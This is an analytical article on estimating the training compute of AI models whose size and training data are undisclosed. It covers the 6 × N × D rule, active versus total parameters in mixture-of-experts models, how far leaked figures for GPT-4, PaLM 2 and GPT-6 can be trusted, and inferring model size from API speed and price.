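# Estimating the training compute of AI models whose size and training data are undisclosed

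## What must be guessed when a developer withholds a model's size and training data?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Models with more training compute generally perform better, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* argues that comparing models fairly depends on knowing their training compute. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that keeps the largest public database of these figures.

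A language model's size and the amount of text its developer trained it on are nearly enough to work out its training compute. Until early 2023, developers commonly published both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish neither for their leading models, so outsiders must infer both before they can calculate the compute.

### The rule and a worked case

The usual rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

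N is the number of active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a model that it uses to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word). D is the number of tokens the model is trained on. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database, counts repeated text each time it is used, so a developer who trains on the same trillion tokens twice has trained on two trillion.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four.

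Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is one of the largest models for which both numbers are public. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This matches the rule's estimate, but the match is only weak evidence for the rule because developers tend to use it themselves. A calculation that starts from the chips is a better test. For the older Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI multiplied the 1.72 million chip-hours Meta had reported by the chip's top speed, assumed that the run achieved 40% of that speed, and got 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4 × 10²³, which is about 9% higher. The 40% is itself an estimate, so some of that closeness is luck.

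Suppose Meta had published its model's 405 billion parameters but not its token count. The rule would then give 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per trillion training tokens, and we would have to guess the number of tokens. A 2022 DeepMind study found about 20 tokens per parameter to be the most efficient ratio, which would imply 8.1 trillion tokens and 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But some developers use far more tokens per parameter. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that applies the rule to a range of open models, puts Alibaba's Qwen3 models at 36 trillion tokens. Training a 405-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both guesses would have been reasonable, but the second estimate is more than four times the first.

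Knowing the number of training tokens but not the model's size would leave an even wider range of possible compute. Meta trained Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each, but the smaller one took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the compute of the larger. In practice nobody would confuse the two, because the larger model is slower, more expensive and more capable, and outsiders use such clues to estimate a model's size. When both numbers are missing, the errors multiply, so a size guess three times too high and a token guess twice too high make the compute estimate six times too high.

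### Total and active parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token, so its parameter count can go straight into the rule. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which have two parameter counts that need to be distinguished.

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Total parameters are all the parameters the model stores, while active parameters are those used to process a given token. Because training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, the rule counts only active parameters.

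Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, shows how far apart total and active parameter counts can be. Anyone can download its parameters and check its size. The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 1.04 trillion total parameters, 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Each token goes to 8 of 384 experts and to one more expert that all tokens share. With active parameters, the rule gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters by mistake would give 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 32 times too much.

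Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B are easy to compare because they were trained on almost the same number of tokens. Kimi K2 has about two and a half times as many total parameters, but training it took about a twelfth of the compute.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × active × tokens | Same sum with total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B (dense) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
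| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

A model's total parameter count can't be converted into its active parameter count at a fixed rate. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar design, Kimi K2 has 54% more total parameters but about an eighth fewer active ones. Multiplying the total by the share of experts in use doesn't give a good estimate either. For Kimi K2, this gives 22 billion active parameters (8/384 of 1.04 trillion), a third below the true figure, because the attention layers and the shared expert also process every token. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and uses 16 of 896 experts, according to SemiAnalysis,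 a research firm that measures how fast models run. The same calculation gives 50 billion active parameters for K3, which is probably too low for the same reason.

Developers have a good reason to give a model many more total parameters than active ones. In small-scale experiments, the Kimi Team held the number of active parameters fixed and added experts, and the models' prediction error kept falling. A model using one expert in 48 reached a given error with 1.69 times less compute than a model using one in eight. A rumour that a closed model has "a trillion parameters" is therefore of little use for estimating its training compute unless it is clear whether the figure refers to total or active parameters.

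### Who makes the estimates, and how

Epoch AI's database is the main source of these figures. According to Epoch's *AI scaling* page, it covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 to the present and was updated on 24 November 2026. Epoch uses it to measure trends and has found, for example, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Much of the research and development chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, also relies on Epoch's data. Forecasters need compute figures too, to estimate how many models will fall under rules that apply above a set amount of compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) addresses this question for the years to 2028. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, counting only publicly announced models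 whose compute it can estimate.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run as "training compute". This excludes earlier experiments, which can be very expensive.

When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it has two main methods. It can count the operations, using the 6 × N × D rule for language models, or it can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilisation, the fraction of the chips' top speed that a run achieves, which is typically 30–50% for large runs. When details of every kind are scarce, Epoch estimates compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of better-documented models.

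Epoch's preferred method requires a model's size (N) and the amount of data it was trained on (D), but developers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service, withhold both. Facts about hardware and spending are more likely to become known. Epoch couldn't use its preferred method for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 3 Opus. It based its GPT-4 estimate on second-hand reports about the chips and training time, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate on Anthropic's comments that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and its Claude 3 Opus estimate on benchmark scores.

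Epoch's preference for estimating compute from N and D rather than from hardware is also doubtful when N and D are themselves guesses. Raising the assumed utilisation from 30% to 50% changes a hardware-based estimate by a factor of 1.7, whereas the two reasonable guesses about Llama's token count were more than a factor of four apart, even with its size known exactly. If the chip count and training time are known reliably, the hardware method may well be more accurate for a closed model, and Epoch's stated reason for ranking it second is weak in that case.

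### The end of disclosure

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still disclose its size, as the largest developers did for some years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, training tokens and training FLOP for models that the public could not download: 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, 280 billion and 325 billion for DeepMind's Gopher, and 70 billion and 1.34 trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla. For each model, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per training token gives the compute figure in the table.

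OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's parameter count, dataset size or training compute in the technical report it published with the model in March 2023. It did write that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but it gave no compute figure for those models either.

Outsiders began guessing within weeks, and one early guess was probably far too high. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied published scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and data) to the performance curve in OpenAI's report, and estimated that the model had on the order of 17 trillion parameters. Training it would have needed about 28 trillion tokens, when the largest reported dataset held 1.4 trillion. Under the rule, that training would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP,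 about 140 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Epoch's figure is also an estimate, but even if it were ten times too low, the early guess would still be more than ten times too high.

Other leading developers followed OpenAI. By 2026, Stanford HAI found that frontier labs had stopped reporting parameter counts. Its chart of published model sizes has been flat at around a trillion parameters for three years, which it thinks probably understates the real growth. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news report on OpenAI's August 2025 release, lists the model's architecture, training methods and data as "undisclosed", and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic revealed little about how it built Claude Opus 5 in 2026.

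Across the whole database the gap looks moderate. Epoch AI has a parameter count for 64% of its 3,731 models and a training compute figure for 38%. Those shares include Epoch's own estimates, though, and they cover seven decades of mostly small models. The picture at the top is much worse. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries and gives the basis for most of the estimates:

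| Basis of the compute figure | Models |
|---|---|
| Parameter count and dataset size | 7 |
| Compute announced by the developer | 1 |
| Hardware, cost, benchmark scores or comparison with other models | 17 |
| No figure, only a judgement that the model is probably above 10²⁵ | 8 |

The seven models in the first row come from Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and Aramco. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 has an estimate based on a parameter count and a dataset size. All eight models without a figure are from OpenAI or Google.

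Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, its training compute may still have to be estimated. Anyone can download Mistral Large 2 and count its parameters, but Mistral never disclosed the number of training tokens, so Epoch had to estimate the compute from an earlier model, details of the training cluster and benchmark scores.

For the months after that list ends, a rougher indicator is whether the strongest models are open-weight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* ranks models up to December 2025 by a combined benchmark score and lists none of the top 13 as open-weight. The highest-ranked model it lists as open-weight is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, whose name gives its parameter counts, 235 billion in total and 22 billion active.

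The missing figures also make it hard to tell which training run is the largest. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A later model may well have used more compute, with too little public evidence for outsiders to estimate how much.

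## How far can leaked and reported figures be trusted?

Outsiders can apply the rule directly to a few closed models because someone has leaked, or claims to know, their size or token count. GPT-4 is the best-known case, and most accounts of how OpenAI trained it trace back to one article.

### The GPT-4 leak

SemiAnalysis published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information from "many sources", but named none of them. The free opening put GPT-4 above 1 trillion parameters. The detailed figures were for paying subscribers, but a copy of the full text was on GitHub by the next day.

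Patel and Wong described a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and about 55 billion further parameters that every token uses. Each token goes to two experts. That makes 1.83 trillion total parameters (16 × 111 billion + 55 billion) and 277 billion active ones (2 × 111 billion + 55 billion), which they gave as about 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. By their account OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens. This count includes repeats, since the training went through the text twice and the code four times, so it is the right one for the rule:

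6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

They also described the hardware: about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% of their top speed. An A100's top speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that was then usual for training. The shorter run at the higher utilisation gives

25,000 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.36 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

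and 100 days at 32% gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ again.

The two methods agree to within about 1%, but this probably isn't strong confirmation, because Patel and Wong most likely calculated the utilisation from the parameter and token counts. If so, the hardware calculation only reverses theirs. Utilisation is usually calculated by dividing the operations a run needed by the most its chips could have done in the time. Dividing the rule's answer by what 25,000 A100s could do in 90 days gives 36%, and for 100 days it gives 32%, which are exactly the two ends of the range in the article. If somebody at OpenAI had measured the utilisation, it would more likely be a single number than a range that falls as the assumed run gets longer.

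The test is fairer without their utilisation figure. At the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, the same chips and days give between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule's answer falls inside that range, so the leaked size and token count are consistent with the leaked hardware. This rules out some mistakes. For example, if 1.8 trillion were the number of active parameters, training would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice what the chips could have done in 100 days at full speed. But all the inputs come from the same article, and a source who was wrong about the whole project, or who made up a consistent set of numbers, would also pass the test.

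Some of the article's other numbers are less consistent. Patel and Wong put the work of generating one token at about 560 "TFLOPs", or 560 trillion operations, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion. Their training cost of $63 million, at $1 per chip-hour, implies a run of 105 days. They also considered 13 trillion tokens far too few for the most efficient training, although that is 46 tokens per active parameter, more than twice the ratio of 20 that DeepMind had found. These discrepancies are weak evidence against the leak itself, but they suggest that the article mixes what the sources told Patel and Wong with their own calculations, and a reader can't always tell which is which.

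### How many sources there really were

Others had given figures for GPT-4's size before SemiAnalysis did. In March 2023 the news site Semafor, which had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history, reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters, according to *GPT 4*, a page on the website LifeArchitect that collects such figures. In June, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which adds up to 1.76 trillion.

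Hotz's total parameter count is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's, but he describes a different structure, which changes the compute estimate. If each token went to two of Hotz's eight experts, the model would have at least 440 billion active parameters. Training it on 13 trillion tokens would then take at least 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 50% more than SemiAnalysis's figures imply.

The close totals could mean that two people with separate knowledge were both right, or that both had heard the same rumour. The second is easy to believe, because Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, responded to Hotz's claim by saying he "might have heard the same", and guessed that people were passing such information around without wanting to say it aloud. When information spreads this way, a dozen well-placed people may agree because one of them told the others.

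In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote speech that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. This is the nearest thing to outside confirmation. Huang may well have known, since Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used, but he may also have been repeating a figure that had been public for eight months. In either case, his figure doesn't show how many of the parameters are active.

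Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP shouldn't count as further confirmation, because it too rests on second-hand reports. Epoch AI acknowledges this and uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, the lowest of its three confidence grades. People who reuse the numbers tend to leave out this caveat. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), published on Epoch AI's own site, refers without qualification to "the 90 to 100 days it took to train the original GPT-4". By contrast, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that "leaked data" suggests the same figures for chips and days.

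An updated source can also keep figures calculated from an older estimate. LifeArchitect's page now lists GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters, but the same entry still describes it as about 5.7 times the size of GPT-3. That ratio matches Semafor's earlier figure of 1 trillion parameters, while 1.76 trillion would make GPT-4 about ten times the size of GPT-3.

### Documents, partners, executives and analysts

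A reporter who has read a company's internal documents is a better source than a rumour, but can still be wrong. In May 2023, a week after Google announced PaLM 2, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported, from internal documents CNBC had seen, that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google declined to comment, but the leaked size is consistent with its earlier public statement that PaLM 2 was smaller than the original PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

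The token count is less certain. Two months later Patel and Wong wrote that Google had "allegedly" used about 5 trillion tokens for PaLM 2, which would raise the compute estimate by 39%. CNBC's figure is better sourced, because its reporter had seen documents. But the article also describes PaLM 2 as "trained on 340 billion parameters", which confuses the model's size with its training data, and a reporter who makes that mistake might also miss a second parameter count or dataset in the same documents. *PaLM 2 release* (2023), from the newsletter The Memo, listed the parameter and token counts as "confirmed by CNBC", although CNBC was their original source and Google had confirmed neither.

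Model sizes in Microsoft researchers' papers are not always inside information, though readers have taken them for it because Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and runs its models for customers. In October 2023, *CodeFusion*, a Microsoft paper on generating computer code, listed the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at 20 billion parameters. The figure drew attention because the GPT-3 models that this model descended from went up to 175 billion. The authors soon withdrew the paper, saying that the number came from an uncited Forbes article and that they had no direct knowledge of it.

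*MEDEC*, a December 2024 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington on finding errors in medical notes, gave sizes for several closed models, including about 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 175 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper says that most of the sizes are estimates. They also look like estimates, since Microsoft had no obvious way of knowing the size of an Anthropic model, and the figure for GPT-4, 1.76 trillion, is the same as Hotz's eight times 220 billion. Epoch AI had published an estimate of about 200 billion for GPT-4o earlier that month. *MEDEC* may have repeated it, so the match is not evidence that either figure is right.

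Executives know how big their models are. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. But he had good reason to want to impress investors, and the Grok 5 figure was a plan for a model xAI had not yet released. He also didn't say whether he meant total or active parameters. He far more likely meant total, but we can't confirm that from the compute figures alone. If all 3 trillion were active, Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 would allow for up to 28 trillion training tokens, which is an ordinary amount of training data.

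Analysts such as Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis and co-author of its GPT-4 article, talk to many people in the industry, but their remarks can be loose. In a mid-2026 Sequoia podcast, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he mentioned in passing that GPT-4o was "roughly the same size, slightly smaller than DeepSeek V3", an open-weight model with 671 billion total parameters. He gave no number for GPT-4o, so citing him as saying it has 600 billion parameters would make his remark sound more precise than it was. He needed only a rough comparison to argue that Western labs had been designing models to suit their chips as early as DeepSeek had.

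*MEDEC* gives a figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, about a third of what it would have if it were near DeepSeek-V3's size. The difference in training compute could be even greater, with the larger model needing less. About 5.5% of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are active for each token. If GPT-4o had 600 billion parameters and the same active share, it would use 33 billion per token, and training it would have taken about a sixth of the compute needed for a dense model of 200 billion parameters on the same number of tokens.

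### The ten-trillion-parameter GPT-6

In the summer of 2026, a claim spread that OpenAI's next model, then codenamed Astra, had 10 trillion parameters. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 put the figure in the headline of an article published on 10 August, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026). The headline presents the figure as a rumour, but the text opens by announcing that the 10-trillion-parameter GPT-6 will come out that month. A few lines later, the writer says that if Astra really has 10 trillion parameters, it is more than five times the size of GPT-4, using the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 from the earlier leak. Further down, the writer drops the condition and marvels that GPT-6 has reached 10 trillion.

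The article credits the release date to an account on X called ChrisGPT. Its only sources for the size are unnamed people, who in July put the new model's scale at "about 10T" and its predecessor's at "about 4T token". Tokens measure training data, so the 10T figure may not be a parameter count. Parameters are still the more likely meaning, because 10 trillion tokens would be a small training set for a leading model in 2026. If so, whoever wrote "4T token" either mixed up the units or copied the phrase without thinking.

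The financial site Wallstreetcn republished 新智元's text the same morning, with a summary stating as fact that GPT-6 has up to 10 trillion parameters. By 30 August, *预估为GPT-6模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, had cited many media and industry leaks for the view that Astra was probably GPT-6, and added that it might reach 10 trillion parameters. Two of these three reports are the same article, and the third names nobody who could have known the size, though a reader who saw all three would count at least three sources.

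Remarks about other things can look like support for a number like this. On 25 August SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI's new in-house chips would be useful for "future 10–20 trillion parameter models". *GPT 6*, LifeArchitect's page on the model, reproduces this line, which is about what the chips could handle one day. Before the July leaks, Patel was speaking hypothetically when he said in the Sequoia podcast that if OpenAI's model had more than 10 trillion parameters, it probably wouldn't fit on Cerebras's chips.

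OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which would be consistent with a much larger model but gives no figure. By early December no better-sourced figure had appeared. The rumour may be true, but the articles that repeated it in August added no evidence for it.

### Judging a leaked figure

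For each number in a leak, an estimator should ask who could have known it. A chip supplier knows roughly how many chips a customer bought and may know how much memory the customer's models need, but is unlikely to know the token count. The engineers who run a finished model for customers must know its total and active parameter counts, but needn't know anything about its training data. A leak can therefore give the correct model size but the wrong token count. If several reports share an odd detail, such as the 1.76 trillion figure in *MEDEC*, they probably come from the same source and should count as one report.

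A reported parameter count can also be ambiguous, because it may mean total or active parameters. People who pass on a single large number seldom say which, though for a big recent model it is nearly always the total. An estimator then has to assume an active share, which is about 3% in Kimi K2 and, if the leak is right, about 16% in GPT-4. A 10-trillion-parameter GPT-6 could therefore have anywhere from about 310 billion to 1.6 trillion active parameters, and each trillion training tokens would take between 1.9 and 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even with a confirmed total, the compute would be uncertain by a factor of five, before adding any uncertainty about the number of tokens. Patel said in the podcast that OpenAI's models were "much more sparse" than Anthropic's, meaning that a smaller share of their parameters is active, which favours the lower end of the range.

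A model's name may also cover more than one version. Google offered PaLM 2 in four sizes, and CNBC didn't say which had 340 billion parameters, though the largest is the natural guess. OpenAI trained the version of GPT-4 that can read images on about 2 trillion further tokens, according to The Decoder's summary of the SemiAnalysis report. At 280 billion active parameters, that adds 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15%, so a comparison between GPT-4 and another model should make clear whether it includes this extra training.

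Checking a figure against known hardware can show that it is false, but not that it is true. For example, a check would have exposed a claim that all of GPT-4's parameters were active. *What’s Inside GPT‑6’s ‘Spud’ Release?*, from Lao Guo's Learning Space, gave a detailed account of a GPT-6 that OpenAI had supposedly released on 14 April 2026. According to this account, the model had 5 to 6 trillion parameters, of which about 10% were active, and OpenAI had used roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in an 18-month effort. OpenAI released no GPT-6 that month, yet the numbers fit together well. Training 550 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do that in about five weeks. The account also gave an existing model, GPT-5.4, 1.8 trillion parameters, the same size that SemiAnalysis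 had reported for GPT-4 three years earlier.

The best check on a leaked or reported figure is the size or weights the developer later publishes, but for most of these models the developer has published neither yet. OpenAI has not published a parameter count for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, nor has Google for PaLM 2. Google has come closest, by saying that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM, but that is as consistent with 500 billion parameters as with 340 billion.

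## What do API prices and output speed say about size?

Any API customer can see a model's price per token and measure its output speed. Both depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs more chips, or more time on each chip. Outsiders can therefore use price and speed to estimate a parameter count, and unlike leaks, this evidence exists for every model on sale. But price and speed also depend on things developers don't disclose, such as their hardware and profit margins. Mixture-of-experts models are harder still to estimate, because price and speed partly reflect total parameters, while the compute formula needs active ones.

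### Why larger models are slower

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, the chips have to read the model's weights (the stored values of its parameters) from memory, so

time per token ≥ bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second.

Nvidia's H200 chip, for example, holds 141 GB and reads 4.8 TB per second. A dense model with 200 billion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each takes up 200 GB. Eight H200s together read 38.4 TB per second, so they need at least 5.2 milliseconds to read the weights once, which limits each user to about 190 tokens per second. A model with 1.8 trillion 8-bit weights, the size reported for GPT-4 in leaks, wouldn't fit on eight chips. Sixteen could hold it, but would need 23 milliseconds per token, for a limit of about 43 tokens per second. If a service delivers 100 tokens per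 second to a user on sixteen H200s, it can't be reading 1.8 trillion weights for each token.

The weak point of this argument is the number of chips, which outsiders rarely know. On 64 H200s, reading the same 1.8 trillion weights takes 6 milliseconds, and the limit rises to about 170 tokens per second. The limit also doesn't keep falling as models grow, because a provider that adds chips to hold more weights also adds bandwidth. An H200 can read its entire memory in 29 milliseconds, so bandwidth alone would allow about 34 tokens per second for a model of any size. To rule out a very large model, an estimator also has to consider the cost of using so many chips and the time they lose exchanging results.

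### How a provider trades speed against cost

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, built a model of these costs at Epoch AI. It starts from a dense model on a single chip:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, and C the chip's operations per second. The batch size, b, is the number of user requests the chip handles together. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the larger of the two.

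The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch but does the arithmetic separately for each request. Adding requests therefore takes no extra time until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, at b = p × C ÷ 2B. For Nvidia's H100, that is about 300 requests. If a provider had only 30 requests to batch, each request would receive tokens no faster, but each token would cost ten times as much.

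Splitting the weights over more chips shortens the time needed to read them, but the chips then have to combine their results about four times per layer. With Erdil's figures, each of these steps takes about 11 microseconds before any data moves. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, so the delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token. Extra chips can't remove these delays, so output speed has a ceiling. In a simpler version of this calculation, the ceiling is 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, reached on 26 H100s, and only 56 for GPT-4 with the architecture Patel and Wong described, reached on 173 chips.

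Few providers would run a model at its maximum speed, because the smaller batches and extra chips that give each user faster output also raise the cost per token. Each model can therefore be run at many combinations of speed and cost, and an outsider sees only the one the provider has chosen.

The chips also have to read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier in a conversation and, unlike the weights, is separate for each user. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, a request with 100,000 tokens of context needs a 36 GB cache. With more than seven such requests in a batch, the chips spend longer reading the caches than the weights. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token of context, although it has more than five times as many parameters. Short requests are therefore better for inferring size from speed, because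 the chips have little cache to read.

Erdil derives that, for dense models and short requests, output speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, this rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model, both in line with the fastest providers using Nvidia chips at the time. The rule also fits Google's PaLM models, whose best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Erdil cautions that the agreement is partly luck, because several effects the derivation omits seem to cancel out.

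Estimating size from speed means using the rule in reverse, which magnifies errors. Size varies with the inverse square of speed, so a model that runs half as fast for reasons unrelated to its size will look four times as large.

### Total or active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, active parameters determine the arithmetic, but the amount of reading depends on the batch, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses one expert in s, and all experts are equally popular, the share of experts that a batch of b requests needs is

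1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

The leaked GPT-4 design uses 2 of 16 experts per token, so s is 8. A single request needs an eighth of the experts, but 8 requests need 66% of them and 32 requests need 99%. Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384 experts, and a batch of 200 requests needs over 98% of them. A busy service therefore reads nearly all of the model at every step, so total parameters determine how much memory and bandwidth it needs. Active parameters matter most when arithmetic is the bottleneck. It usually is when the model processes a user's input, because the chips can work on all the input tokens at once.

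Erdil's predictions for four models on H100s, at $2 per chip-hour, show how this affects speed and cost:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 (leaked design) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 61 | $4.53 |

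The figures are based on 16-bit weights for GPT-4, 8-bit weights for the others, and customers who will pay much more for faster output. GPT-4 has more than four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but the two run at the same speed, so they can be told apart only by cost.

DeepSeek-V3's size is harder to estimate from speed or cost. If we assumed it was a dense model and compared its speed with that of Llama 3 70B, the square-root rule would give about 60 billion parameters. Its cost, which lies between those of the two Llama models, would suggest about 340 billion. Neither estimate is close to its 37 billion active or 671 billion total parameters. The model is fast because its experts can run on separate chips with little communication, so the provider can spread it over 54 chips, compared with 7 for Llama 3 70B. The extra chips add to the cost.

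### Epoch's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In the best-known use of this method, *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models as of December 2024. OpenAI was then serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charging $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, ran at no more than 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

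Erdil used an internal Epoch model to estimate the possible speeds and costs of running GPT-4, and scaled-down copies of it, on H200s at $3 an hour. To run comfortably above 100 tokens per second at GPT-4o's price, with some allowance for profit, a model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of 1.8 trillion is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion total parameters. He wrote that the figure "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which gives a range of about 100 to 400 billion. If GPT-4o was almost as large as DeepSeek-V3, as Dylan Patel later remarked, its size was outside that range.

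The method gave the size only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the 200 billion figure also depends on the GPT-4 leak. It can't independently support other figures based on the same leak.

The estimate also counts total parameters, not just active ones. Erdil scaled down GPT-4, a mixture-of-experts model, and a copy one-eighth the size would have only about 35 billion active parameters. Training it would take 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens, about a sixth of what a dense model with 200 billion parameters would need. Not knowing whether the model is dense or mixture-of-experts therefore adds more uncertainty to the training compute than the factor of two that Erdil gave for the size.

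Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was even less certain. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second and charged $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a provider with a very efficient set-up might be able to run the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. He assumed Anthropic was charging well above cost, so Sonnet had to be considerably smaller than GPT-4. He also noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context, and settled on about 400 billion parameters.

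The assumption about Anthropic's profits is doubtful. According to the investor Tom Tunguz, the company's gross margin in 2024 was −94%, meaning that it spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue. A company-wide loss doesn't prove that Anthropic was selling API tokens below cost, since it also served free users. But if it was only breaking even on the API, the speed and price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fit a model of up to about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than four times Erdil's figure.

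### What prices alone can show

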